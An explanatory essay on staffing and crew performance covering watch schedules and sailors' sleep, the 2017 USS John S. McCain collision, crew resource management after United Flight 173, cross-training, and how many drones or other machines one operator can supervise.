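Staffing a post around the clock takes 24 × 7 = 168 hours a week. At 40 hours per person, that is 168 / 40 = 4.2 people, before leave and training. Suppose leave, sickness and training take six hours a week from each person. The post then requires 168 / 34, or about 4.9 people. If outgoing and incoming staff also overlap for 20 minutes at each of the week's 21 shift changes, that adds seven hours and brings the total to about 5.1 people.

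Crews at sea don't work a 40-hour week. The number of qualified people determines how long each of them stands watch, and everything else has to fit into the rest of the day.

| Qualified people per post | Watch per day | Watch per week | Left each day after watch and 7.5 hours of sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 hours | 42 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 3 | 8 hours | 56 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 2 | 12 hours | 84 hours | 4.5 hours |

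The time in the last column has to cover meals, washing, drills, paperwork and repairs. When there is too little of it, some of the work doesn't get done. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported GAO's finding that most of the Navy's surface ships, carriers and submarines were too short-staffed to complete routine maintenance at sea.

Sailors also lose sleep. The Navy's standard calls for sailors to have at least 7.5 hours a day available for sleep, but GAO reported in 2023 that those in the surface force were averaging 5.25. Officers may sleep even less. From a 2020 survey, GAO estimated that 14% of them had slept seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment, while 67% had slept five or less. The average shortfall of enlisted sailors on surface ships, compared with the number required, nearly doubled from 8% in October 2016 to 15% in September 2020.

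More people would help with poor sleep but would not fully solve it. In the Navy's fiscal 2022 survey, workload was the leading cause and uncomfortable mattresses came second.

### When the watch falls

The timing of a watch matters as well as its length. Many US Navy ships traditionally used three teams on a schedule of five hours on and ten off, which sailors called the "five and dime". Since 24 doesn't divide by five, one of the day's watches lasts only four hours. The destroyer USS Fitzgerald, for example, had a watch from 22:00 to 02:00 on the night of its own collision in June 2017, according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. If the other watches follow from there, one team's duties look like this:

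| Day | On watch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00–07:00 and 17:00–22:00 |
| 2 | 07:00–12:00 and 22:00–02:00 |
| 3 | 12:00–17:00 |
| 4 | Same as day 1 |

This comes to 24 hours over three days, or eight a day, the same as a schedule of four hours on and eight off. But the time for sleep changes each night. On the first night, the team can sleep from 22:00 until shortly before 07:00. On the second, it comes off watch at 02:00 and can sleep until the ship's working day begins. On the third, it has to sleep in the early evening, when most people find it hard to sleep, and get up before 02:00. Anyone who then works through the day without a nap is awake for about 20 hours.

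Nita Shattuck and Panagiotis Matsangas of the Naval Postgraduate School studied this schedule in the reactor department of an aircraft carrier. *Operational Assessment of the 5-h On/10-h Off Watchstanding Schedule on a US Navy Ship* (2016) found that sailors averaged about seven hours of sleep a day but still reported excessive fatigue. That average can include a good night followed by two bad ones. In a related comparison, sailors did better on a reaction-time test when they worked three hours on and nine off, which puts each watch at the same time every day. The school's researchers also found that three on and nine off worked better than six on and six off aboard a destroyer.

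These comparisons partly reflect the number of people available. A schedule of three hours on and nine off needs four teams, each standing watch for six hours a day. Five on and ten off needs three teams, and six on and six off needs two, each standing watch for twelve hours a day. Some of the benefit of the four-team schedule may therefore come from the shorter hours.

A ship with only three qualified teams can still keep the same watch times every day by using four hours on and eight off. One team then always has the unpleasant watch from midnight to 04:00, but its members can get used to sleeping at a regular time if the ship avoids drills and announcements while they sleep. This seems like the first thing to try, since it needs no extra people.

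### Staying alert and handing over

Even a rested person detects a smaller share of rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth (1948) measured it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. People watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and had to press a key when it occasionally took a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and about a quarter or more in each half hour after that. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse.

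Later research suggests that the decline occurs partly because people become less willing to report a doubtful signal, as well as less able to notice one. A lookout who has seen nothing for an hour doesn't expect to see anything, and so may dismiss a faint signal as a mistake.

Changing posts can provide some of the benefit of a rest if the new post is different enough. Moving from lookout to helm is a change, but moving from one radar screen to another may not be. European aviation rules apply the same idea to airport security staff, who normally may not study X-ray images of bags for more than 20 minutes at a time.

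But each change of post is also a handover, and the new person needs time to find out what is going on. Suppose a fresh lookout spots 95% of approaching ships for the first half hour and 85% after that, and nobody spots anything during a handover. The table shows the share spotted over a four-hour watch.

| Time in the post | Handover takes 2 minutes | Handover takes 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 82% | 70% |
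| 30 minutes | 89% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 85% | 85% |

Lookouts should change every half hour if a handover takes two minutes, but do best not to change at all if it takes four. A crew should therefore find out how long its handovers take before it adopts a rotation that worked elsewhere.

A poor handover can also cause errors much later, because the new person doesn't know what to look for. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer and colleagues studied nine hospitals that trained junior doctors to hand over patients in a standard format. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a 23% drop. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the training, so other changes may have contributed, but it suggests that better handovers can prevent many of these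 errors.

If everyone on a bridge hands over at once, nobody there has seen the last hour's traffic. Staggering the changes keeps someone there who can correct a newcomer, without adding any handovers. It may also help to delay a change until a difficult manoeuvre is over, since a tired crew that knows the situation may do better than a fresh one that doesn't. The NASA study of tired but familiar airline crews is consistent with this.

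### Ships with more than one crew

A ship can usually stay at sea longer than its crew should. Each of the US Navy's ballistic missile submarines therefore has two complete crews, called Blue and Gold. One crew takes the submarine on patrol, typically for about 77 days, and then both work together on maintenance in port before the other takes it out. The crew ashore can rest and train. Having two crews allows more patrols from an expensive submarine but requires twice as many qualified people, so it makes sense when submarines are scarcer than crews.

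The Navy tried rotating crews with fewer people on the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters. Under the original plan, three crews would share two ships and keep one always deployed. Crews would fly out to relieve each other every few months, which would save the ship long voyages home. The ships were also highly automated, with a core crew originally set at 40. The first of them, USS Freedom, went to Singapore in 2013 with about ten more people than that, but GAO found that the core crew still slept only about six hours a day.

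In September 2016, after engineering failures on several ships, the Navy dropped the plan and decided to give most of the ships their own Blue and Gold crews. It also merged the core crew and the specialists who operated the ship's interchangeable weapons and sensors into one crew of about 70. The Navy wanted a simpler arrangement with more stable crews and a stronger sense of ownership. A crew that will get the same ship back is more likely to know about a small fault and has more reason to fix it properly.

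The new plan grouped the ships in fours. Three ships in each group would have two crews each, and the fourth, used mainly for training, would have one. Four ships therefore needed seven crews of 70, or 490 people, compared with six crews of 50, or 300 people, under the old plan. The two totals don't count exactly the same people, because the larger crew included specialists who had previously been separate. Still, the ship was supposed to need fewer people, and its first crewing plan left little room for things to go wrong.

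Two crews per ship can also give sailors more time at home. Older research described by Military Times suggests that this time may matter more to them than the length of a deployment. The Center for Naval Analyses found in data from 1986 to 1999 that first-term sailors were no less likely to reenlist after deployments of more than eight months than after typical six-month ones. But sailors with the quickest turnarounds between deployments had a reenlistment rate 1.9 percentage points lower than those with more usual turnarounds. This difference is small, and deployments of nearly eleven months, like those of 2026, are well beyond the usual range.

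### The collision of USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The accident began when the destroyer's commander tried to help a crew member who had too much to do.

At 05:19 the helmsman of the USS John S McCain was controlling both steering and speed. The commanding officer noticed him struggling to stay on course, so he told him to keep steering and gave control of the speed to the lee helmsman, who sat next to him. This was a reasonable way to divide an overloaded role. Commanders normally separate the two duties in busy waters, according to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, Singapore, 2018). But the McCain was already surrounded by traffic, and nobody had discussed the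 change beforehand.

To carry out the order, the crew had to transfer control of the propellers from one console to the other. Someone transferred the steering as well. These are the main events, from the US Navy's timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | The lee helm console takes over steering, and the rudder moves to the centre |
| 05:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering |
| 05:22:07 | The lee helmsman slows the left propeller but not the right one |
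| 05:23:01 | Aft steering, a backup station at the stern, takes over steering |
| 05:23:16 | The helmsman takes it back |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes it again, with the controls set 33 degrees to the left |
| 05:23:58 | The ships collide |

The sequence lasted 3 minutes 19 seconds, and the steering worked throughout. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to counter the current, so the ship began to drift left when the rudder moved to the centre. The transfer had also unlinked the two throttles, which normally moved together. The lee helmsman slowed only one propeller, and nobody was checking how he carried out his orders. For more than a minute, the other propeller pushed the ship further left, towards the tanker.

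The McCain's crew had also removed a safeguard by steering in backup manual mode, which let any station take control by itself. In the normal mode, people at two stations had to act before control could move between them. The commanding officer told investigators that the backup mode gave a more direct connection to the steering, and captains of similar ships had told him they preferred it too.

### Qualified on paper

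Several of the sailors who controlled the steering that morning were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had a different steering system. Soule, summarising the NTSB's findings in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, writes that the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate of the watch, a more senior sailor on the bridge team, were both on loan. Both said they had been trying to transfer control of only the propellers, and it remains unclear which of them transferred the steering. The commanding officer had signed the boatswain's mate's qualification on the day the sailor came aboard, before the sailor had used the McCain's bridge equipment at sea.

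The tank crews at Fort Carson coped well with strangers, but the soldiers kept their usual roles in the same model of tank. The Antietam sailors also had familiar roles, but they had to carry out the same order with different actions at an unfamiliar screen. A commander who borrows someone should therefore ask what equipment they have used as well as what role they have held.

Borrowing alone doesn't explain the collision. The helmsman belonged to the McCain, but he had joined the Navy only that February and had been qualified for seven weeks. He didn't realise that the console next to his controlled the steering. The ship's qualification process did not require anyone to demonstrate a transfer between consoles, and according to the US Navy, the senior officer responsible for training standards didn't understand the procedure either. A lee helmsman from the McCain's own crew might well have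 made the same mistake.

Pressing an emergency button would have restored control of the steering and probably prevented the collision, according to the NTSB findings that PassageMaker reprinted. The helmsman didn't press it because he thought it would send control to aft steering. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's safety, skipped that step because she thought the ship was still in backup manual mode, but the mistaken transfer had changed the mode.

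### Tired people and a late change of watch

The 14 people on the bridge had averaged 4.9 hours of rest in the previous day, and the lee helmsman hadn't slept at all the night before, according to Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019). The NTSB found that acute fatigue had affected their awareness of the situation and their response to it. This is plausible, because to work out who had the steering, someone had to question the helmsman's report and look at the next console. But rest would not have taught anyone a procedure they had never learned. The probable cause statement in the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) cites the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, and does not include fatigue.

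The ship had better-qualified people for this passage, but they were not yet on duty. They belonged to the sea and anchor detail, the team the Navy uses to enter port, which would have included a master helmsman and a qualified engineering lee helmsman. The commanding officer had scheduled the detail to start at 06:00, about 40 minutes after the ship entered the busy channel, although his navigator, operations officer and second-in-command had recommended starting earlier. Without the collision, every key post would have changed hands in heavy traffic. The US Navy concluded that the collision would have been unlikely if the detail had started well before the ship entered the channel.

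I think the timing and the missing training mattered most. In open water, the crew could have spent three minutes working out where steering control had gone without hitting anything. If they had practised the transfer, they would not have lost track of it. Fatigue and the lack of a safeguard made a small mistake harder to prevent and correct.

More people on the destroyer's bridge would probably not have helped, since there were already 14. The tanker's officers worked four hours on and eight off, and the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau found the bridge team well rested but short-handed. Company rules required five people for the strait, but the team had four, and then three after the lookout felt ill and went below. The NTSB thought that extra people on the tanker's bridge were unlikely to have changed the outcome, because the destroyer turned so late.

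Still, GAO concluded that crew shortages had contributed to the Navy's fatal collisions in 2017.

### What the Navy changed

Some changes required only an order or new equipment. The Navy told its ships to broadcast their position in heavy traffic, which the McCain had not been doing. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this bridge system use backup manual mode only in emergencies, and that helmsmen, lee helmsmen and boatswain's mates prove that they can transfer control between stations. The NTSB also found that the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. In 2019 the Navy said it would return to physical throttles on its destroyers.

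Sleep has been harder to fix. The Navy issued a fatigue policy in 2017 and planned to replace watches of five hours on and ten off with schedules that follow the body's daily rhythm. In 2021 GAO found that ships had applied the policy inconsistently. The Navy had already updated it in December 2020 to direct ships to follow the fatigue guidelines. But the average of 5.25 hours of sleep comes from a report the Navy sent to Congress in March 2023, so the new rules had not yet given most sailors enough sleep.

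GAO made eight recommendations in 2021, and the Navy has carried out four. It now collects data on fatigue, compares crew sizes with the number of sailors ships require, sets crewing targets based on risk, and can use the required numbers to project how many people it will need. The four recommendations still open are mostly about using this information to address the problem.

| Still to do | Latest status GAO gives |
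|---|---|
| Use fatigue data to find the causes | Lead office assigned by January 2026; a way forward expected by September 2027 |
| Deal with the causes | Crew-rest policy extended to carriers; new mattress design due by September 2028; crews still short |
| Help ships that don't follow the policy | Checks introduced; no new information as of January 2026 |
| Allow for training time when setting crew sizes | Partly done as of September 2025 |

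Two trials that tracked sailors' sleep with wearable devices showed promise, but the Navy had no dedicated funding to expand them. In August 2026, the Navy told Military Times that it was applying sleep science to crew rest on long deployments. The published averages are too old to show whether this is working.

Better schedules will help only so much while the Navy has thousands of empty posts at sea. A captain with three qualified helmsmen can give them regular hours immediately, but needs a fourth to give them shorter hours. If the fourth comes from another ship, someone has to make time to teach them the new console before they stand a watch alone.

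## Crew resource management, shared knowledge and cross-training

The McCain's bridge had plenty of people, but they did not work out together which station had steering control. Airlines had seen similar failures in the 1970s, when qualified crews crashed aircraft they could have landed. They responded with crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to communicate, share tasks, check each other's work and speak up.

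### The crash of United Airlines Flight 173

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people on board was descending towards Portland, Oregon, when the crew lowered the landing gear and felt a thump. A corroded joint had come apart and let the right main gear drop too fast, which disabled the switch for its cockpit light. The flight engineer checked the indicators on top of the wings, which showed both main gears were down and locked. The aircraft then circled for about an hour while the crew discussed the gear and prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. It ran out of fuel and crashed about six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people.

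Figures in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) show how predictable this was. The aircraft began circling at about 17:12 with some 13,334 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute:

13,334 / 220 ≈ 61 minutes

At 17:49 the gauges showed 5,000 pounds of fuel, enough to last until about 18:13. Soon afterwards, the captain was planning to land at about 18:05 with 4,000 pounds left, although the aircraft would burn about 3,500 pounds by then. The aircraft crashed at about 18:15.

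The first officer, who was flying, asked about the fuel several times, and the flight engineer warned that another 15 minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". But neither said how many minutes of fuel were left or that they had to land now. When the first officer said that they were losing an engine, the captain asked why.

The NTSB blamed the captain for not monitoring the fuel or responding properly to the others' comments about it. It also cited the first officer and flight engineer for either not grasping the danger or not getting their concern across. The aircraft was flyable and had three people in the cockpit, but apparently nobody had the specific job of watching the fuel while the captain dealt with the landing gear.

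NASA and the airline industry held a workshop in 1979 on crew coordination and on how crews could use all their available resources (Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues, 1990). The US military had already trained flight crews as teams in the 1950s, and Pan American had already begun "crew concept training" after a series of accidents in the Pacific (Flight Safety Foundation, 1995). The encyclopedia article *Crew resource management* credits the NASA psychologist John Lauber with the name, originally "cockpit resource management", and describes the programme United launched in 1981 as the first comprehensive one at a US airline.

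### What CRM adds to a crew's routine

CRM begins with a briefing, in which the crew agree on the plan, who will do what, and what would make them change the plan. The briefing is meant to catch mismatched assumptions. United instructed captains in its manual to say how much time the flight attendants had to prepare the cabin, but the captain of Flight 173 set no deadline. If the crew had agreed to head for the runway at 5,000 pounds of fuel, whether or not the cabin was ready, anyone who saw the gauge reach that figure would have had a reason to speak. A short-handed crew may skip the briefing because its members come straight from other jobs, and anyone who arrives late then starts work without knowing the plan.

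During the flight, one pilot flies and the other monitors. The monitoring pilot watches the aircraft's path and instruments, usually handles the radio, and calls out anything that looks wrong. This should catch slips by the pilot flying, and also fixation by the whole crew on a single fault. A full crew can still lose its monitor if that person has to take on other work. On Flight 173, the fuel gauges were readily visible to the captain and the flight engineer. With about 4,000 pounds of fuel left, the captain sent the flight engineer to check on the cabin, and he was away for about four minutes.

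In a read-back, the person receiving an instruction or a number repeats it so that the sender can catch any mishearing. At 17:49 the first officer asked what the fuel gauges showed, the captain answered "Five", and the first officer repeated "Five". The read-back was correct but did not help, because neither said what the number meant. "Five thousand pounds, about 23 minutes" would have been harder to ignore. In a short-handed crew, read-backs can become a formality because the sender has already turned to the next task and isn't listening.

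When the person in charge makes a mistake, someone junior has to challenge it. CRM courses often teach this as a series of steps that start politely and become more forceful. The first officer might ask how much fuel is left, then say that it will run out in 20 minutes, then propose turning for the airport now. If the captain still doesn't respond and the danger is immediate, the first officer takes action. The first officer of Flight 173 mostly stayed on the first step. The NTSB pointed out that a captain may take a colleague's silence as agreement, so someone who hints at a problem and then goes quiet may seem to agree. It recommended teaching captains to involve their crews and teaching other crew members to be assertive. A short crew may have a newcomer in place of the person best able to object, or nobody in a position to notice the mistake.

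Workload sharing is meant to keep people from neglecting tasks because they have too much to do. Crew members say when they are overloaded, and the leader reassigns or postpones some of their work. This needs somebody with time to spare, which a short crew may not have. The crew may then have to delay, as the crew of Flight 173 did by circling, but this is dangerous if the delay uses up something they need, such as fuel. They can also ask for help from outside. United's dispatcher knew the planned landing time and expected the fuel to be low by then. But company rules required dispatchers to estimate an airborne flight's fuel only in a hijacking or if contact was lost for 20 minutes. The dispatcher might have helped by calling at 18:05 to ask why the aircraft had not landed.

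After the work, the crew debrief by going over what happened, including errors that did no harm this time, so that they don't repeat them. A captain might learn that the first officer's casual question had been meant as a warning. Debriefing is easy to give up when a crew is short of people, because the work is finished and everyone needs to sleep or start the next job. The consequences of skipping it come later, and in a crew whose members often change, they may affect somebody else.

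### Evaluations of CRM training

Researchers usually evaluate this training at four levels: whether people like it (reactions), whether their knowledge and attitudes change (learning), whether they act differently at work (behaviour), and whether the organisation has fewer accidents. The evidence gets weaker with each level.

In *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 published accounts of such training in aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Trainees generally liked it, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the researchers could not tell whether it had improved safety.

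The US Navy has taught CRM since the late 1980s, and every naval aviator has to take ground training and pass an evaluation in flight or in a simulator each year. O’Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, analysed 51,570 survey responses from aviators. About 83% agreed that their unit's programme was improving performance and safety. However, 85% of responses across the whole survey were equally positive, so aviators may simply have been giving favourable answers.

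Aviators were also generally knowledgeable about CRM, and more than 500 who completed an attitude questionnaire strongly supported open communication. But they tended to think that they were as effective in an emergency as in normal operations, while recognising that others were not. This matters for a short-handed crew, because someone who doesn't expect stress to affect them has less reason to ask for help or accept a check.

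O'Connor and colleagues did not measure behaviour, but they cite five earlier studies in which naval aviators used more of the skills immediately after training. Other research suggests that the benefits fade. The best way to measure behaviour is probably to watch crews fly whole missions in a simulator, though this is much slower than handing out a questionnaire. Helmreich argued in *Social Psychology on the Flight Deck* that assessing a full crew under mission conditions gives the most valuable information.

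The researchers examined 238 serious mishaps involving tactical jets and helicopters from 1997 to 2007. At least one CRM failure contributed to 68.9% of them. Neither the overall mishap rate nor the rate of CRM-related mishaps changed significantly from year to year.

The steady rate is weak evidence that the training failed. The Navy was already training everyone in 1997, so a programme that prevented the same share of mishaps every year would also have produced a steady rate. To measure the effect, the researchers would have had to compare trained crews with untrained ones, or at least with crews from the years before training began. They considered it unethical to withhold the training from some squadrons because there was evidence that it improves teamwork.

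Accidents are also too rare to reveal modest improvements. Tactical jets had about eight CRM-related mishaps a year. If such mishaps occur at random at a constant rate, the yearly totals follow a Poisson distribution, for which

standard deviation = √(average number per year)

With an average of eight mishaps a year, the standard deviation is about 2.8, so chance alone would put most years between about 3 and 13. Suppose the Navy had compared the five years before a new course with the five years after it, with the same amount of flying. The course would have needed to cut these mishaps by more than half for the Navy to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Few training courses achieve that, and over ten years the aircraft and the missions would have changed too.

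The share of mishaps that involve a CRM failure isn't a good measure either. Earlier studies put it at 45% for 1986 to 1990 and 56% for 1990 to 1996, so it seems to have risen as the training continued. But the share can rise because other causes become less common. For example, if 56 of 100 mishaps involve a CRM failure and better engines prevent half of the other 44, the share rises to 56 of 78, or 72%, even though teamwork is no worse. Investigators who have taken the training may also be more likely to recognise a CRM failure.

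An organisation that adopts CRM should therefore not expect its accident record to show within a few years whether the training works. It can find out sooner whether crews brief, read back and challenge each other, although better behaviour doesn't guarantee fewer accidents.

### Knowledge held in common or spread among specialists

CRM teaches crews what to do, but its practices work better if crew members understand each other's work. A flight attendant who knows how quickly a DC-8 burns fuel can better estimate how long there is to prepare the cabin. Researchers use the term "team cognition" for knowledge that helps team members anticipate and coordinate, and they have studied two ways a team can hold it.

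A crew can have a shared mental model, in which members' knowledge overlaps, and transactive memory, in which members know different things and also know who knows what. For example, one submariner understands the hydraulics, another understands the electrical system, and everyone else knows whom to ask.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), combined 231 correlations from 65 studies. After correcting for measurement error, they estimated correlations of 0.38 between team cognition and performance and 0.43 between team cognition and teamwork behaviour such as coordination. Transactive memory correlated more strongly with performance (0.44) than shared mental models did (0.32). These correlations correspond to about 19% and 10% of the variation in performance.

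This seemed to favour spreading knowledge among specialists, but the ranking changed when *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) added newer studies. Knowledge that members held in common was now more strongly related to performance, and knowledge spread across the team was more strongly related to teamwork behaviour. The difference between the two estimates is probably too small for a crew to base its training on. Both are also correlations, and teams that perform well may learn more about each other as a result.

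The difference between the two matters more when someone leaves. Suppose each of four specialists knows ten procedures that nobody else does. If one leaves, the crew loses a quarter of its procedures, and knowing whom to ask no longer helps with those. If two people know each procedure, the crew loses none when one person leaves, but it has to learn twice as much. When a crew is short of training time, it makes sense to duplicate only the knowledge it might need in a hurry, and to write down the rest or know whom to call.

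*Conditioning team cognition* (2023), another meta-analysis, found that team cognition matters most when the team's composition, leadership, structure or technology does little to support performance. The shared display in the drone experiments and the standard phrases of tank gunnery are examples of such support. A short-handed crew improvising with merged roles and a stand-in leader has lost some of it, so the crew needs to rely more on what its members know about each other.

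### A three-person drone crew

Shared knowledge was not enough to save Flight 173. The captain and first officer had both said "Five", so both knew the most important fact, how much fuel was left, and all three people in the cockpit could have calculated how long it would last. But they did not talk through what it meant and reach a decision.

Nancy Cooke and colleagues argued that team cognition lies largely in this kind of interaction, a view later called interactive team cognition. They studied it with a simulated drone, first at New Mexico State University and then at Arizona State University. Three people fly the drone to photograph targets on the ground. The pilot controls its heading, speed and altitude. The payload operator adjusts the camera and takes the photographs, and the planner works out the route and passes on information about each target.

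None of the three can do the job alone. The planner has to tell the pilot about any restrictions near the next target, the pilot and payload operator have to agree on an altitude that suits the camera, and the payload operator has to say when the photograph is good enough to move on. Even if everyone knows that the camera needs a suitable altitude, the pilot may learn the right one too late, after passing the target. A record of who told whom what, and when, would reveal this problem, which a test of each person's knowledge before the mission would miss.

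*The Role of Individual and Team Cognition in Uninhabited Air Vehicle Command-and-Control* (Cooke, DeJoode and colleagues, 2004) describes two experiments in which 20 teams flew several 40-minute missions. Some teams sat together and others worked from separate places, and the researchers also varied the workload. A higher workload reduced performance. Working apart did not, but it affected what people knew and how they worked together.

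This is encouraging for an organisation with one expert and several crews, since the expert might be able to join each crew remotely. But drone operators get most of their information through screens and speech wherever they sit, whereas a firefighter advising from another building couldn't feel the heat or catch the end of a ladder. The workload result also suggests that an expert who joins several crews may become overloaded, even if the distance does no harm.

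In a third experiment, Cooke and colleagues recruited five expert teams whose members had long worked together over networks, for example in internet video games. Several of them learned the drone task faster than ordinary teams had. The researchers concluded that this shared background was enough to speed up learning, which is plausible, but the players may also have been unusually good with simulations. A comparison with skilled players who had never met would show how much of the advantage came from having worked together. Researchers later used the same testbed to gather the evidence on mixed teams described above, and they have also used it to test a synthetic pilot.

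Based on these experiments and a reanalysis of earlier data, Cooke and colleagues recommended paying more attention to how teams coordinate as they work and less to static knowledge. The two approaches are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because people who understand each other's roles should be better at sending the right information at the right time. Experiments on cross-training can test this.

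### Teaching people each other's roles

Cross-training can be shallow or deep. In positional clarification, people hear or read what their colleagues do. In positional modelling, they watch others perform those roles, and in positional rotation they do the work themselves. Each deeper form takes more time and equipment.

Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1996), in *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning*, found that cross-training improved teamwork, communication and performance. The results did not support their prediction that the effect would depend on workload. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998), in *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*, tested 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task and found that rotation was an effective way to cross-train.

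*The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (Marks, Sabella and colleagues, 2002) examined how cross-training helps in two computer-simulation experiments, the first with 45 teams and the second with 49. In both, cross-training gave team members more similar ideas of how they should work together. The results also indicated that this shared understanding improved performance by improving coordination, which supports both accounts of team cognition.

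Sabella's *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance* describes a study comparing clarification with modelling among 135 psychology students in 45 three-person teams. This is probably the first experiment in the 2002 paper rather than additional evidence, since Sabella also worked on that paper and the number of teams is the same.

These experiments tested whether cross-training helps people work with their colleagues. A short crew often needs one person to take over a missing colleague's job, which is more difficult. An hour's explanation of the gunner's role may help a loader anticipate what the gunner needs, but it won't make the loader a competent gunner. The moved-up tank crews at Fort Carson shot badly despite classroom lessons about each other's roles. Preparing a substitute requires practice in the role and some way to test the result.

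### What cross-training costs

Practice in a second role takes time from the first. The laboratory experiments can't show how much this matters, because students who have just learned a simulation have no specialist skill to lose. The trade-off is still easy to describe. Let L be the loss in the regular operator's success rate, G the gain in the stand-in's success rate, and a the share of the time that the regular operator is missing. Cross-training improves the average success rate in that role if

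a > L / (L + G)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cross-training lowers a specialist's success rate from 90% to 87% but raises the stand-in's from 40% to 70%. L is 3 and G is 30, so the training is worthwhile if the specialist is missing more than about 9% of the time. If the specialist's rate fell to 80%, the threshold would be 25%. With roughly one post in eight (12.5%) empty, as on US Navy ships in 2026, a crew would benefit in the first case but not the second.

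This calculation leaves out the stand-in's own duties. Cross-training lets more of the crew do a given job but doesn't add working hours, so it helps most when the stand-in's usual work can wait. Mistakes also do more harm in some roles than in others, so a captain might accept a small loss of skill in the galley but not at the reactor controls.

A shortage also makes cross-training harder to arrange, because the people who could teach the missing skill are standing extra watches. A crew that expects to lose people should cross-train before the shortage begins. Once it is short-staffed, it may only be able to explain roles in briefings and have people watch each other work during quiet periods.

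A crew rarely needs to train everyone in every role. With five roles, a crew of five specialists needs five qualifications in total, and a fully cross-trained crew needs 25. If each person also learns one colleague's role, so that every role has two qualified people, the crew needs only ten. It can then cover any single absence, but perhaps not two at once.

The best cross-training policy depends on how the crew's tasks depend on each other. Bokhorst, Slomp and Molleman (2004) simulated manufacturing teams and found that the ideal policy differed between production lines and other layouts, according to UC San Diego's annotated bibliography *cross training*. A crew that works in sequence might first train people to cover the role that would stop everyone else's work if it were empty. Lookouts who work separately and already do the same job might benefit more from using the training time to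 sleep.

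## How many machines one operator can supervise

If an organisation is still short of people after cross-training, it can have each person supervise more machines. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one operator can supervise at an acceptable standard. The machines may be drones, robots or driverless cars, and a similar limit applies to people who review the work of AI agents.

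### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it ready to be left alone again. While one machine works by itself, the operator can attend to others, and the number of others is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the first machine gives

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

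Suppose each machine can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. The operator spends the first 2 minutes on one machine and the next 10 on five others, finishing just as the first needs attention again. The fan-out is 1 + 10/2 = 6.

This leaves the operator no spare time and assumes that no machine has to wait. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied the control of several drones at once, therefore added waiting time to the formula. A machine may wait because the operator hasn't noticed it needs help, has to work out what it was doing, or is busy with another machine.

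fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + time spent waiting and regaining awareness)

If waiting and reorientation add two minutes to each intervention, the fan-out falls to 1 + 10/4 = 3.5, so the operator can supervise three machines. Each machine would have to work alone for 20 minutes instead of 10 to bring the fan-out back to six.

The waiting time grows with the number of machines. The table uses standard queueing formulas and assumes that reorientation takes no time. The averages are still 10 minutes and 2 minutes, but both times vary at random.

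| Machines | Average wait for the operator (minutes) | Share of time each machine is working | Machines working on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 78% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 75% | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 67% | 4.0 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 58% | 4.7 |

Going from six machines to eight nearly doubles the wait but keeps less than one more machine working. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens during the wait. A drone that has finished photographing a field can circle for five minutes, but if a drone has lost sight of a suspect, the suspect may escape in that time. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) that fan-out varies so much with the task, the controls and the machines' behaviour that no single number applies everywhere.

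### Monitoring drones and running missions

The number of machines an operator can supervise can differ greatly between two parts of the same job. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) tested experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room, improving the displays over the course of the work.

At first, five operators each monitored the health of five drones. They compared 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist and could see only one drone's readings at a time. Checking a drone took five minutes, so checking all five took 25. Finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average, and the operators said they couldn't imagine handling a sixth drone.

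The researchers then showed all the drones on the screen at once and had the software mark each reading as normal, close to its limit or faulty. Operators noticed faults in about five seconds on average, even with ten drones. When a single icon on the map summarised each drone's health, they managed 15 to 17 drones. The operators no longer had to search for faults, which left them more time per drone.

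Another improvement to the display reduced fan-out. Graphs of how each reading had changed helped operators find the source of a fault in under five minutes in 95% of cases. But each operator could supervise only about ten drones, because investigating faults took up more of their time. Supervising more drones would have meant leaving more faults unexplained.

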